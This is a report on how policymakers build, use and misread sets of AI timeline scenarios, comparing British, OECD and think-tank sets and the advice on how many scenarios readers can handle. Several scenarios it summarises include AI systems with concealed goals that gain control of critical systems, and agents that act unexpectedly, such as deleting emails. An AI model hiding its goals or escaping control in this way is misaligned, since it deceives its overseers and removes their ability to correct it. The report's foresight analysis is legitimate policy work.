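# How policymakers use and misread sets of AI timeline scenarios

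## What an AI timeline scenario set is

An AI timeline scenario set is a group of descriptions, usually three to five, of how far artificial intelligence might advance by a given date, most often 2030. Governments, international bodies and research groups publish these sets for policymakers, meaning the officials, advisers and elected politicians who prepare or make public decisions.

Many of these readers have to make decisions that depend on when AI will be able to do most cognitive work, and experts disagree about that date by decades. One ministry may have to decide this year whether to fund a long retraining programme for office workers, while another decides how large a safety regulator to set up. A clerk who retrains now will get more than twenty years of work out of the course if the date is 2050, but may finish just as software takes over the new job too if it is 2029.

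The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the British government's current set, contains both kinds of future. In its Slow Burn scenario, job losses stay mostly within junior and routine roles, while in Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers by 2030. The scenarios differ even more in the problems a regulator would face. AI agents in Slow Burn sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails. In a third scenario, Take-Off, AI systems with concealed goals have significant control over critical systems. The office says that estimating how likely these futures are is outside the scope of the work.

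### The terms

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which its makers offer without claiming that it will happen. A scenario set is several scenarios published together and meant to be read together. For example, a family driving to the airport for a morning flight might write down three scenarios, one with a clear road and a forty-minute drive, one with roadworks, and one with a closed bridge. They could then use the set to choose a departure time that works in all three.

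A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable it is, and later events can prove it right or wrong. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The estimate depends heavily on how that level is defined, just as an estimated time of arrival at an airport depends on whether arriving means reaching the car park or the gate.

The base case is the future that a plan or budget assumes unless someone specifies another. If a family's plan to leave at eight assumes a clear road, that is its base case, even if nobody said so. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. A commuter who has driven a route for ten years can estimate the odds of a delay fairly well. Nobody can do that for a road that opened yesterday if two traffic engineers disagree about how quickly drivers will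 find it. The Government Office for Science uses the term somewhat more widely, to include cases where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and holds that more data or calculation will not resolve them.

A scenario may leave out things that its writers fully expect. The British government's first set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), describes five worlds in which the UK government introduces no new AI policy, although the report calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Leaving out a probable event would be a mistake in a forecast, but here it gives officials a world without a policy in which to test that policy. The set also deliberately excludes any largely benign future.

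Sets also differ in how they handle time. The British set fixes the date at 2030 and varies the capability trajectory, or how fast AI abilities advance. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, does the same. Other sets vary the date at which AI reaches a fixed capability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Convergence Analysis, a research group that argues for scenario planning in AI governance, gives an example from the economist Anton Korinek with three cases: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five.

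A scenario set can fix a date and describe what AI will be able to do by then, or fix a capability and estimate when AI will reach it. Readers cannot confidently convert one answer into the other. Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expect fairly slow progress up to 2030 but still expect AI to match or surpass human abilities in later decades. A scenario in which progress slows by 2030 therefore leaves open how capable AI will eventually become.

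### The sets in use

The British and OECD sets come from public bodies. *The future of AI*, a set for the same audience, comes from a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents that set as help for decisions under deep uncertainty. Two other publications offer similar material in different forms. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, tells a single dated story with alternative endings. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about short descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030.

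| Set | Publisher | Date | Scenarios | Probabilities attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2030 Scenarios* | Government Office for Science, UK | Built 2023, published April 2025 | 5 | None in the scenario summaries |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science, UK | June 2026 | 5, on 3 capability trajectories | None |
| *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* | Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | February 2026 | 4, with 8 variants | None |
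| *Advanced AI* | Özcan and colleagues, Centre for Future Generations | July 2025 | 5, each with 2 endings | None |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 1 story with 2 endings | None on the story as a whole; its makers publish separate forecasts |
| Expert panel question | Forecasting Research Institute | Summer 2025 | 3 | Panellists forecast how the panel will vote in 2030 |

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted readers to think through each future and the choices leading to it. The OECD paper also gives no probabilities for its four scenarios, and it carries a notice that readers should not report it as the organisation's official view. A minister who announces that "the OECD expects" one of them is therefore mistaking a scenario for a forecast and wrongly presenting it as the OECD's position.

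Scenarios with similar labels can describe different futures. In the OECD scenario Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in October 2025, when Hobbs and colleagues stopped gathering evidence. The British set of June 2026 has no such scenario, so an official who relies on it alone never has to consider a plateau. Even its lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and AI writes nearly all code in both of its slow scenarios.

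Part of that difference may come from timing. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showing that the leading models of February 2026 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled human about 12 hours. Any scenario that started from the capabilities of October 2025 was already out of date by then. The first British set also became outdated. Its makers wrote it quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and warned that parts of it might soon be out of date, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

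### How far apart the experts are

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, gives a good view of specialist opinion that year. To count as AGI in the survey, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

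The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Someone copying the 2050 figure into a briefing can easily leave out the condition. Multiplying the 80% chance by the 50% chance implied by the median year gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

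Others expect AGI far sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies, put AGI one to four years away. Counting from early 2026, that means 2027 to 2030. The report, which language models largely drafted and researchers checked, places the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s. The company leaders' earliest date is nearly forty years before the panel's 75% mark.

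Some of this gap comes from disagreement about what counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues define it as performing most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is looser than the panel's test. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey's 2047 is unrelated to the superforecasters' 2047, which dates from 2026, and should not be quoted as current because it reflects opinion from three years earlier. Even under a single definition, rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Better definitions would narrow the gap but not close it, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

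The panel may be underestimating near-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked it to forecast the longest software task that any AI system would complete at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. This is one measure of one kind of work, and it provides little direct evidence about 2050.

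### What counts as misreading

Misreading a scenario set means drawing from it something that its makers did not put there. One common misreading is to take a single scenario as the base case. For example, a family with three scenarios for a drive might set its alarm for the one with roadworks, because it seems the sensible middle, and ignore the other two. Sarma and colleagues caution planners against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". The word "baseline" may encourage this mistake. The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" across government, and Hobbs and colleagues also call their range of trajectories a baseline. Both mean the whole set, but in budgeting the word commonly means a single projection.

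Readers may also assign probabilities that nobody stated. Listing three versions of the drive on a sheet does not give each a one-in-three chance. AI scenarios have a further problem, because percentages that add up to 100 have no clear meaning when the scenarios overlap and leave gaps. The British makers expect the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to pass from one into another, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that their four do not cover every plausible outcome.

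Readers can mistake a scenario for a prediction when its details are specific enough. In Slow Burn, for example, an AI market correction comes in 2028. The date is there to help officials think through the consequences of a correction. A treasury that included a 2028 crash in its forecasts would be treating an illustrative date as a prediction.

Scenarios can also drop out unnoticed. A report may include five, the briefing on it three and the plan one, without anyone deciding that the others do not matter.

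A policymaker who departs from the makers' advice for a reason is not misreading the scenario set. An official may give Take-Off less weight after reading the expert survey, which contains information the set does not, or more weight because the damage would be so great. Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then judge which group is more likely. Most real decisions require a judgement of this kind, so it should not automatically count as a misreading.

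The working test is whether the official can name the scenario she set aside and give a reason that a colleague could check. The test is imperfect because an official may have had a good reason but never written it down, and the finished plan would look the same if she had overlooked the scenario.

### The evidence, from most to least direct

Few studies have observed policymakers reading AI scenarios and recorded what they concluded, though this would be the best evidence on misreading. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, which means checking how a policy performs in each scenario. The office is describing its own product, and its account shows that departments used the scenarios but not what they understood from them.

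Government plans that cite AI scenarios come next. They involve the people and subject this report covers, and they show which scenarios policymakers used in a decision, but seldom why they dropped the others.

Research on climate, energy and population planning is more useful on process, because officials in those fields have worked with scenario sets for decades under similar pressure from ministers and budgets. Its lessons about institutions should apply fairly well to AI, but its lessons about probabilities apply less well because demographers have long records of births and deaths to work from and AI forecasters have no comparable data.

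Experiments that randomly give students, managers or members of the public different versions of a scenario set can show what causes a reader to prefer one scenario, which field studies mostly cannot. But the participants do not answer to a parliament and will not have to live with the plan, so the results are at best a reason to expect ministry officials to respond the same way.

Expert surveys and guidance from scenario makers are the least direct evidence of how policymakers read scenario sets, even when they deal only with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its panel includes 119 people who work in AI policy, many at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND, but it asked them what they expect of AI, not how they would use a scenario. The publishers' documents are reliable on what a set contains and what its makers intended, and they are the main source for the definitions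 and dates given so far, but they cannot show what readers understood.

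## How many possible futures are reduced to a few scenarios

Teams that build scenario sets consider far more futures than they publish. A reader who sees only the final few may assume that they cover the main possibilities, so it helps to know which futures the team dropped and why. The best evidence is the teams' own accounts of how they built their sets of AI scenarios, but a reader can't tell from these accounts whether another team starting from the same uncertainties would have chosen the same scenarios.

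The simplest method combines two uncertain factors, each with two outcomes, to produce four scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) uses the advance of AI and the development of talent to produce its four scenarios for 2030. Four combinations are few enough to include them all. A set that also has to cover security and relations between states needs more factors, and each added factor with two outcomes doubles the number of combinations.

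### From 32 combinations to five

In 2023, the Government Office for Science used desk research and workshops to list 27 uncertain factors for its first set of scenarios. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. A critical uncertainty is an important factor that is hard to predict, and how it turns out differs between the scenarios in a set.

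The office then gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and responds to requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of AGI improves itself and can set its own goals. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 32 combinations. The office conceded that the two-way split was unrealistic. It used the split only to narrow the choice of scenarios, then restored the detail at the end.

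It used morphological analysis to discard combinations that made no sense. In this method, the analyst lists the factors and the possible outcomes of each, then checks whether each pair of outcomes could occur together. If a pair could not, the analyst removes every combination containing it. For example, a family driving to the airport might list snow or no snow, fast or slow roads, and a flight that is on time or late, which makes eight combinations. If they decide that snow rules out fast roads, they remove two of the eight, one with the flight on time and one with it late.

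The British grid has 40 pairs of outcomes to check, and each pair appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so a few judgements about pairs can rule out most of the combinations. Rejecting four pairs can leave only 13 combinations, if the pairs form a chain in which each shares a different outcome with the next. The office's checks also left 13, though it may have rejected more than four pairs.

Experts can reasonably dispute such judgements. Those at the office's workshops thought low global cooperation went best with high capability and less safe AI, partly because powerful systems could set off an arms race. They matched high cooperation with safer systems. But unsafe AI could also frighten governments into cooperating, as dangerous incidents do in Augmented Growth, a scenario in the office's 2026 set.

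Experts then voted on the 13 combinations to help the office find five that were diverse and interesting enough. The resulting scenarios were:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** open-source developers release highly capable agents that cause both scientific breakthroughs and serious harm.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** large technology firms sell narrow but capable systems that automate jobs, and the public turns against them.
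- **AI "Wild West":** many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools for malicious use spread.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge:** systems with high general ability spread quickly through the economy, and one may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully.
- **AI Disappoints:** capabilities improve more slowly than many expected, and investors look elsewhere.

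The other eight combinations had passed the same consistency checks. The vote favored combinations that were distinct and interesting, and the office also wanted scenarios that differed from what policymakers consider business as usual. The final five are therefore unrepresentative of the 13. If three of the five involve a crisis, that does not mean a crisis is more likely than not.

How extreme the scenarios are also depends on what the experts accepted as plausible. The office counted a scenario as plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen by 2030. It listed more radical outcomes separately as "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely. In one, countries that depend on AI become beholden to technology companies, which can then influence world events at least as effectively as governments do. The office gave no probabilities for its five scenarios,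 but it made a rough judgement of probability when it classed some outcomes as wildcards because they were unlikely.

### The 2026 revision

For its second set, the Government Office for Science split one of the five uncertainties in two, separating the loss of jobs from the use of AI, because a widely used technology may replace few workers. It also scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two extremes. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Morphological analysis is most useful on grids of this size, because checking every pair of scores from different uncertainties takes only 375 judgements.

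Four of the new scenarios are reworked versions of scenarios from 2023. The office added a fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, employers limit what AI may do on its own, and most workers keep their jobs. In Open Frontier, progress slows just as much, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly match the best closed ones, and business opportunities and cyberattacks spread. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people keep control of most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI reaches the same level, but two American companies supply the leading systems and employers replace workers on a large scale. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system hides its real goals.

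The office groups these into three capability trajectories. Progress slows in the first two scenarios, continues in the next two and accelerates in Take-Off. Each scenario also has a score on each uncertainty:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
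| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can describe a good or a bad outcome. A 5 for security means that AI systems behave as intended and malicious use is less severe, but a 5 for displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and access is cheap.

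### How different the scenarios are

The scores make it possible to measure how far apart two scenarios are. The simplest way is to take the difference on each uncertainty and add up the six results. Slow Burn and Take-Off differ by 4 points on capability, 1 on distribution, 3 on security, 3 on adoption, 4 on displacement and 2 on cooperation, which makes 17. The largest possible distance is 24, for two scenarios at opposite ends of all six scales. The same sum for every pair gives:

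| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | – | – | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | – | – | – | 8 |

The British scenarios are fairly diverse on this measure. Even the closest pair, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, differs by a third of the maximum possible distance. The average distance between pairs is 11.6, compared with an average of 9.6 for two combinations picked at random from the 15,625. No set of five could average more than 14.4, because five scenarios cannot all be at opposite ends of the same scale.

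The capability trajectories are a poor guide to which scenarios are similar. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are on different trajectories, but they are more alike than Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which are on the same trajectory. An official who picks one scenario from each trajectory, expecting to cover the set, could end up with the two most similar scenarios.

Small differences in distance mean little because the scores are judgements, and the office's report is inconsistent about them. Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution in the main text but 2 in an annex. Using the annex figure changes Slow Burn's distance from each of the other scenarios by one point, but Transformation Economy and Take-Off remain the closest pair.

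Two scenarios can also be near-duplicates for one department but not for another. A labour ministry might care only about adoption and displacement, where two scenarios can differ by at most 8. Transformation Economy and Take-Off differ by 2 on those scales, and so do Open Frontier and Augmented Growth. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs. For this ministry, only about three of the five scenarios are clearly different.

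A security agency would see Transformation Economy and Take-Off as very different, since one scores 4 for security and the other 1. A treasury would too, because their growth rates differ, which the scores do not capture. In Transformation Economy, unemployed people spend less, which cancels out nearly all the growth expected from AI. In Take-Off, investment and the spending of the rich keep the economy growing fast despite similar job losses.

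A team can also use distances to select for diversity, which means choosing the set of scenarios that differ most from each other. The British experts did this by voting, but a computer can do it if someone first defines "most different". One rule is to make the closest pair in the set as far apart as possible. If an official wanted three of the five British scenarios, this rule would select Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, because every pair is at least 12 points apart. Another rule is to make the average distance as large as possible, which would replace Open Frontier with Slow Burn. Both rules are sensible, but the choice between them determines whether the official reads the scenario with the least disruption.

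A rule based only on difference would also pick combinations that make little sense. The scenario most different from one with six scores of 1 is one with six scores of 5. In that world, AI surpasses experts at nearly everything, anyone can afford the best systems, and those systems are secure. The office expects higher capability to bring tighter control over access and lower security, so it would probably reject this world. The consistency checks therefore have to come before the search for diversity.

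### A ladder and a grid of yes-or-no questions

In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues instead ordered their four scenarios on a single scale, by how far AI capabilities advance. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and used foresight methods such as mapping the drivers of progress. They also extended past trends to make the scenarios more concrete.

In Progress Stalls, AI can quickly do tasks that take a person hours, but it makes mistakes and needs a lot of help. In Progress Slows, it can also do clearly defined tasks that take a person days. In Progress Continues, AI can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month, though it still has trouble learning continually and coping with complex real-world situations. In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategic goals when circumstances change, but robots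 still mostly lag behind people in physical work, except those developed for a specific role.

Capability in this set covers nine kinds of ability, including language, creativity, social interaction and physical manipulation, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The eight variants, two for each step, have their own scores on these scales:

| Step | Variants |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | AI as a Narrow Tool; Simple AI Agents |
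| Progress Slows | Simple Robots; Socially-Limited AI |
| Progress Continues | Forgetful AI; Digital-Only AI |
| Progress Accelerates | Artificial General Intelligence; Superintelligence |

The variants matter because AI may improve faster at some things than at others. A transport ministry planning for driverless lorries needs to know how well AI can see and handle the physical world, and it cannot learn that from a general label such as "continues".

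The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine that would change important decisions and were as independent of each other as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do common multi-step cognitive tasks from low- to average-paid jobs?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Are safeguards strong enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
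- Does anyone know how to keep AI aligned with its developer's goals when people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Are the weights of a very large AI model publicly available?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched major projects to win an AI race?
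- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agreed on binding limits?

Nine such questions allow 512 combinations. The centre removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten broad stories. The yes-or-no format makes this manageable but creates sharp cutoffs. An AI that speeds up research 2.9 times gets the same "no" as one that does not speed it up at all.

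The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios, with two endings each, in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. In Plateau, a shortage of data limits progress while smaller, cheaper models spread. This leads to either a quiet end to large-scale training or a wave of cyber incidents. In Big AI, progress is steady but moderate. It continues in one ending, The Agent Economy, while in the other, Silicon Blackmail, a few private companies dominate and concentrate on commercial products. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident slows development, and the scenario ends in Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause. Arms Race leads to open conflict or a long standoff between rival powers. In Take-off, automated research produces AI far beyond human ability.

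The grid gave the writers a starting point, but later advice and events changed the scenarios. The centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but it added the standoff after experts argued that countries might act more cautiously. It also revised an ending of Take-off after Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, released strong open-weight models.

### What each design leaves out

Some futures, including the stall, are missing from the British set because no combination of scores can describe them. The office ruled out the stall when it defined the capability scale, so the experts had no chance to consider it. Hobbs and colleagues kept the stall because they found too little evidence to dismiss any of their four steps.

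Other futures fit the British scale but are not in the set. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Government Office for Science concedes that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely used, and that this may be wrong. The law, limited access or resistance within organisations could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces, and fewer people would then lose their jobs.

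A scenario could combine Take-Off's capability score with Slow Burn's scores on everything else. It would be only 4 points from Slow Burn, so a simple diversity rule would probably discard it as a near-duplicate. But officials would face a different problem, because AI could already replace most office workers, which it cannot yet do in Slow Burn. A change in the law or in public opinion might then bring the job losses quickly. A labour ministry would want to know which of the two scenarios it was in, but employment figures would look much the same in both.

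The office's revised 2026 set also no longer includes a scenario in which highly capable AI is widely open. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a scenario from the 2023 set, the most capable systems were open-source. The office found that this scenario overlapped with Advanced AI on a Knife Edge and merged the two into Take-Off, where the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. Open Frontier still has strong open models, but the office lowered that scenario's capability score from 3 to 1. Yet the office reports that open models currently match closed ones after about three months.

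The Centre for Future Generations made a related choice when it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It explained that it wanted to limit the number of scenarios and thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it did not consider the omitted futures unlikely. Open Frontier, the British scenario in which open models do best, also includes serious misuse. An official who tests a ban on open-weight models against these two sets will therefore see the dangers a ban might prevent more clearly than the benefits it might destroy, and the ban could look better than it should.

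The centre's other exclusions depend on its view of how the world works. It ruled out a major AI race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI can already speed up AI research threefold, because it thought AI would not otherwise become a high enough security priority. This rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But governments might start such a race because they expect AI to reach that point, and spend heavily for years before it does.

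The centre also treated job losses as a result of other factors, mainly how independently AI can work, so it left them out of its nine questions. The British office instead made displacement a separate uncertainty in 2026, so its set can show similar AI having different effects on employment, as it does in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The British set is therefore more useful to a labour ministry, and the centre's to a foreign ministry, since two of the centre's questions concern rivalry between the United States and China and another concerns a binding agreement.

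The OECD's ladder of scenarios varies only AI capability, leaving readers to make their own assumptions about adoption, employment and international relations. An official can ask what the Progress Continues scenario would mean for tax revenue, but has to work out how employers would use AI with those capabilities. Two departments could start from the same scenario and reach opposite conclusions about jobs without either misreading the paper. However, the scenarios do not assume that capable AI will be widely used.

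These three sets are also less independent than their different publishers suggest. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the 2026 British set, and he and his co-author Dexter Docherty contributed to the centre's work. The British and OECD descriptions of continued progress are very similar. In both, AI completes month-long tasks and works independently within limits that people set. An official who finds the same picture of 2030 in both documents therefore has weaker confirmation than if two teams had worked separately.

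## How many scenarios a reader can use

The British, OECD and Centre for Future Generations teams each produced four or five main scenarios, in line with the usual advice to publish three to five. That advice comes mostly from people who wrote scenarios for companies and reflects what they found workable. Psychologists' estimates of how many items people can hold in mind are similar but come from very different tasks. No published experiment appears to have compared small and large sets of scenarios by how well readers remembered the scenarios, told them apart or made decisions with them.

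### Where the advice comes from

Much of the advice on how many scenarios to use goes back to Pierre Wack, an economist who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile in a management journal, he suggested using three scenarios ideally, and never more than four. One of the three would follow the managers' existing assumptions, to show how fragile these were, and the other two would describe different worlds. The profile calls this a personal suggestion and gives no data for it.

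Around 1970, planners at Shell's French company combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's control of the oil market, to get four scenarios. As Wack recalls in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), they soon found that describing all four in as much detail as an ordinary company plan would almost quadruple their work. This workload is one reason a team can write only so many scenarios, but a reader might still be able to use more.

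In a sequel, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, Wack describes hearing a well-known futurist present six scenarios. Wack found them beautifully written but impenetrable, and doubted that managers who heard them would know what to do. But he was reacting to a single set, and its complexity may have bothered him more than the number of scenarios.

Shell's own history doesn't fit the rule neatly. Its first set for top management had four consistent scenarios that covered a wide range, but it led to no action. Wack blamed the design, because the scenarios laid out the uncertainties without giving managers any basis for judging them. Shell then issued six scenarios in January 1973 and two more nine months later, according to a history in Harvard Business Review (2013). The oil crisis began in October 1973, and the introduction to Wack's first article credits scenario planning with preparing Shell's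 management for such a crisis. Shell's most famous success therefore followed a set larger than Wack's limit, although managers may have paid attention to only one or two of the six.

Other planners from Shell gave similar advice. Peter Schwartz, Wack's successor, recommends two or three scenarios because more would be too difficult to process, according to Japan in Canada's review of *The Art of the Long View*. Kees van der Heijden, in his 1996 book on scenarios, set a minimum of two and wrote that more than four had proved impractical for organisations. A handbook quoted on the blog Business901 describes what Shell found when it tried different numbers. Four scenarios encouraged divergent thinking and two let planners develop very distinct worlds, but three led people to expect that one was the forecast. By that account, Shell's experience counts against three, the number Wack thought ideal.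 All of this advice draws on experience, largely from one company whose executives did not answer to voters.

In a 1993 article, the decision-making researcher Paul Schoemaker stressed that scenarios should be simple and manageable, and reported four experiments. Two tested how scenarios affect the width of people's confidence ranges, and two tested whether people's beliefs were consistent with each other. None was designed to find the best number of scenarios.

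A frequently cited review by Amer, Daim and Jetter (2013) is also weaker support than it may appear. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) cites it for a typical range of three to six scenarios. A literature review can show what planners usually do or recommend, but their agreement adds little evidence if most of them learned the rule from the same few authors.

Sometimes the number of scenarios follows from the method. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's guide for officials, mainly teaches the two-uncertainty method, so its users end up with four scenarios. It allows 80 to 120 minutes for a workshop to describe all four. A third uncertainty would produce eight scenarios and, at the same pace, double the time. The guide says there are always more scenarios than an exercise can include, and that choosing among them is as much art as science.

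### What the memory experiments measured

The psychologist George Miller made the number seven famous in a 1956 article about two main kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a tone and had to say which of several known pitches it was. They began to make mistakes when there were more than about six pitches. In the other, people heard a list of digits, letters or words once and repeated it in order, typically managing about seven items. Miller suspected that the similarity between the two results was a coincidence.

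Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to about four, with a usual range of three to five. The review focused on experiments that made it hard for people to repeat the items silently or group them into larger units. In one task, people see coloured squares for a tenth of a second and, about a second later, say whether one has changed colour. They rarely make mistakes with three squares, but make more and more as the number rises above four.

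The three-to-five rule can't have come from Cowan's range, although the two match, because Wack was already complaining about six scenarios in 1985. The tasks behind Cowan's range are also very unlike reading a report, since the squares in them disappear, whereas an official can reread Slow Burn, put it beside Take-Off and take notes.

It is also unclear what would count as one item. Slow Burn includes a market correction, cautious employers, unreliable AI agents and six scores, which is more than most people could hold in mind at once. But once the official knows the scenario well, hearing its name may be enough to recall most of it. Psychologists call a group of facts remembered as one unit a chunk. A set of five scenarios could therefore be five items for a reader who knows them well and several dozen for one who doesn't.

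Memory matters more when people can't look at the document. A minister who hears a ten-minute briefing before a meeting has to rely on what she remembers, and Wack's complaint was about managers who would hear the six scenarios. A short set may well help her, but memory tests with digits and squares can't show whether her adviser should present three scenarios or five.

### The nearest experiments

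Research on how scenarios affect readers is scarce. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) searched for experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. Two of them, Schoemaker's and Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), tested confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

Kuhn and Sniezek had 186 participants read zero, one or two scenarios of how a quantity might change and then forecast it for the next fifty years. Those who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none, and reading two did not lower their confidence. This is evidence against the idea that several scenarios protect people from overconfidence. It doesn't show how many scenarios are too many, because nobody read more than two.

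*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used experiments and interviews with decision-makers to study scenarios that a computer had helped to select. The method, called scenario discovery, looks for groups of futures in which a proposed policy would fail. For example, a flood barrier might fail if the sea rises quickly and maintenance is poor, so that combination becomes a scenario. The study did not try to find the best number of scenarios, but the method suggests that the number could be based on how many distinct ways a policy can fail.

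Researchers who study charts have tested larger numbers. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) cites an experiment with charts of two and four forecasts, and a 2022 study in which Lace Padilla and colleagues showed a total of 1,299 people line charts of predicted Covid-19 deaths. In the Covid-19 study, people's trust in the charts rose with the number of forecasts and levelled off at about six to nine. They also placed a lot of trust in some very simple charts, including those with a single forecast.

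The result is weak evidence about scenario sets. A reader can take in a line on a chart at a glance, while a scenario may run to several pages, and people can trust a chart without understanding it. Designers can also simplify a crowded chart by combining its forecasts, an approach that *Striking a Balance* (2024) evaluates. Scenarios don't combine in the same way, because an average of Slow Burn and Take-Off would describe a world that appears in neither and hide the differences that officials need to plan for.

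### The work of comparing scenarios

The number of pairs a reader could compare grows faster than the number of scenarios. In a set of *n* scenarios, each can be paired with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

A stress test grows more slowly. Officials can use what van der Heijden calls a scenario-strategy matrix, with policies along one side and scenarios along the other, and make one judgement in each cell. For six policies, the two kinds of work are:

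| Scenarios | Pairs to compare | Judgements for six policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 8 | 28 | 48 |
| 10 | 45 | 60 |

If a team spends ten minutes judging each policy in each scenario, testing six policies takes five hours with five scenarios and ten hours with ten. That may be a good use of time for a national retraining programme, but not for a small pilot scheme.

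Readers rarely need to compare every pair of scenarios. The four OECD scenarios are in order, so a reader can compare each one with the next, which takes three comparisons instead of six. The British scenarios differ in six ways and have no single order, but a labour ministry can compare their displacement scores and ignore most of the rest. Six well-organised scenarios may therefore be easier to use than four badly organised ones.

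### What users did with forty scenarios

Climate research offers a good test of large scenario sets, which AI planning lacks because publishers have kept to a handful of main scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a special report with 40 scenarios of future emissions. They came from four storylines, and the IPCC sorted them into six groups with one illustrative scenario each.

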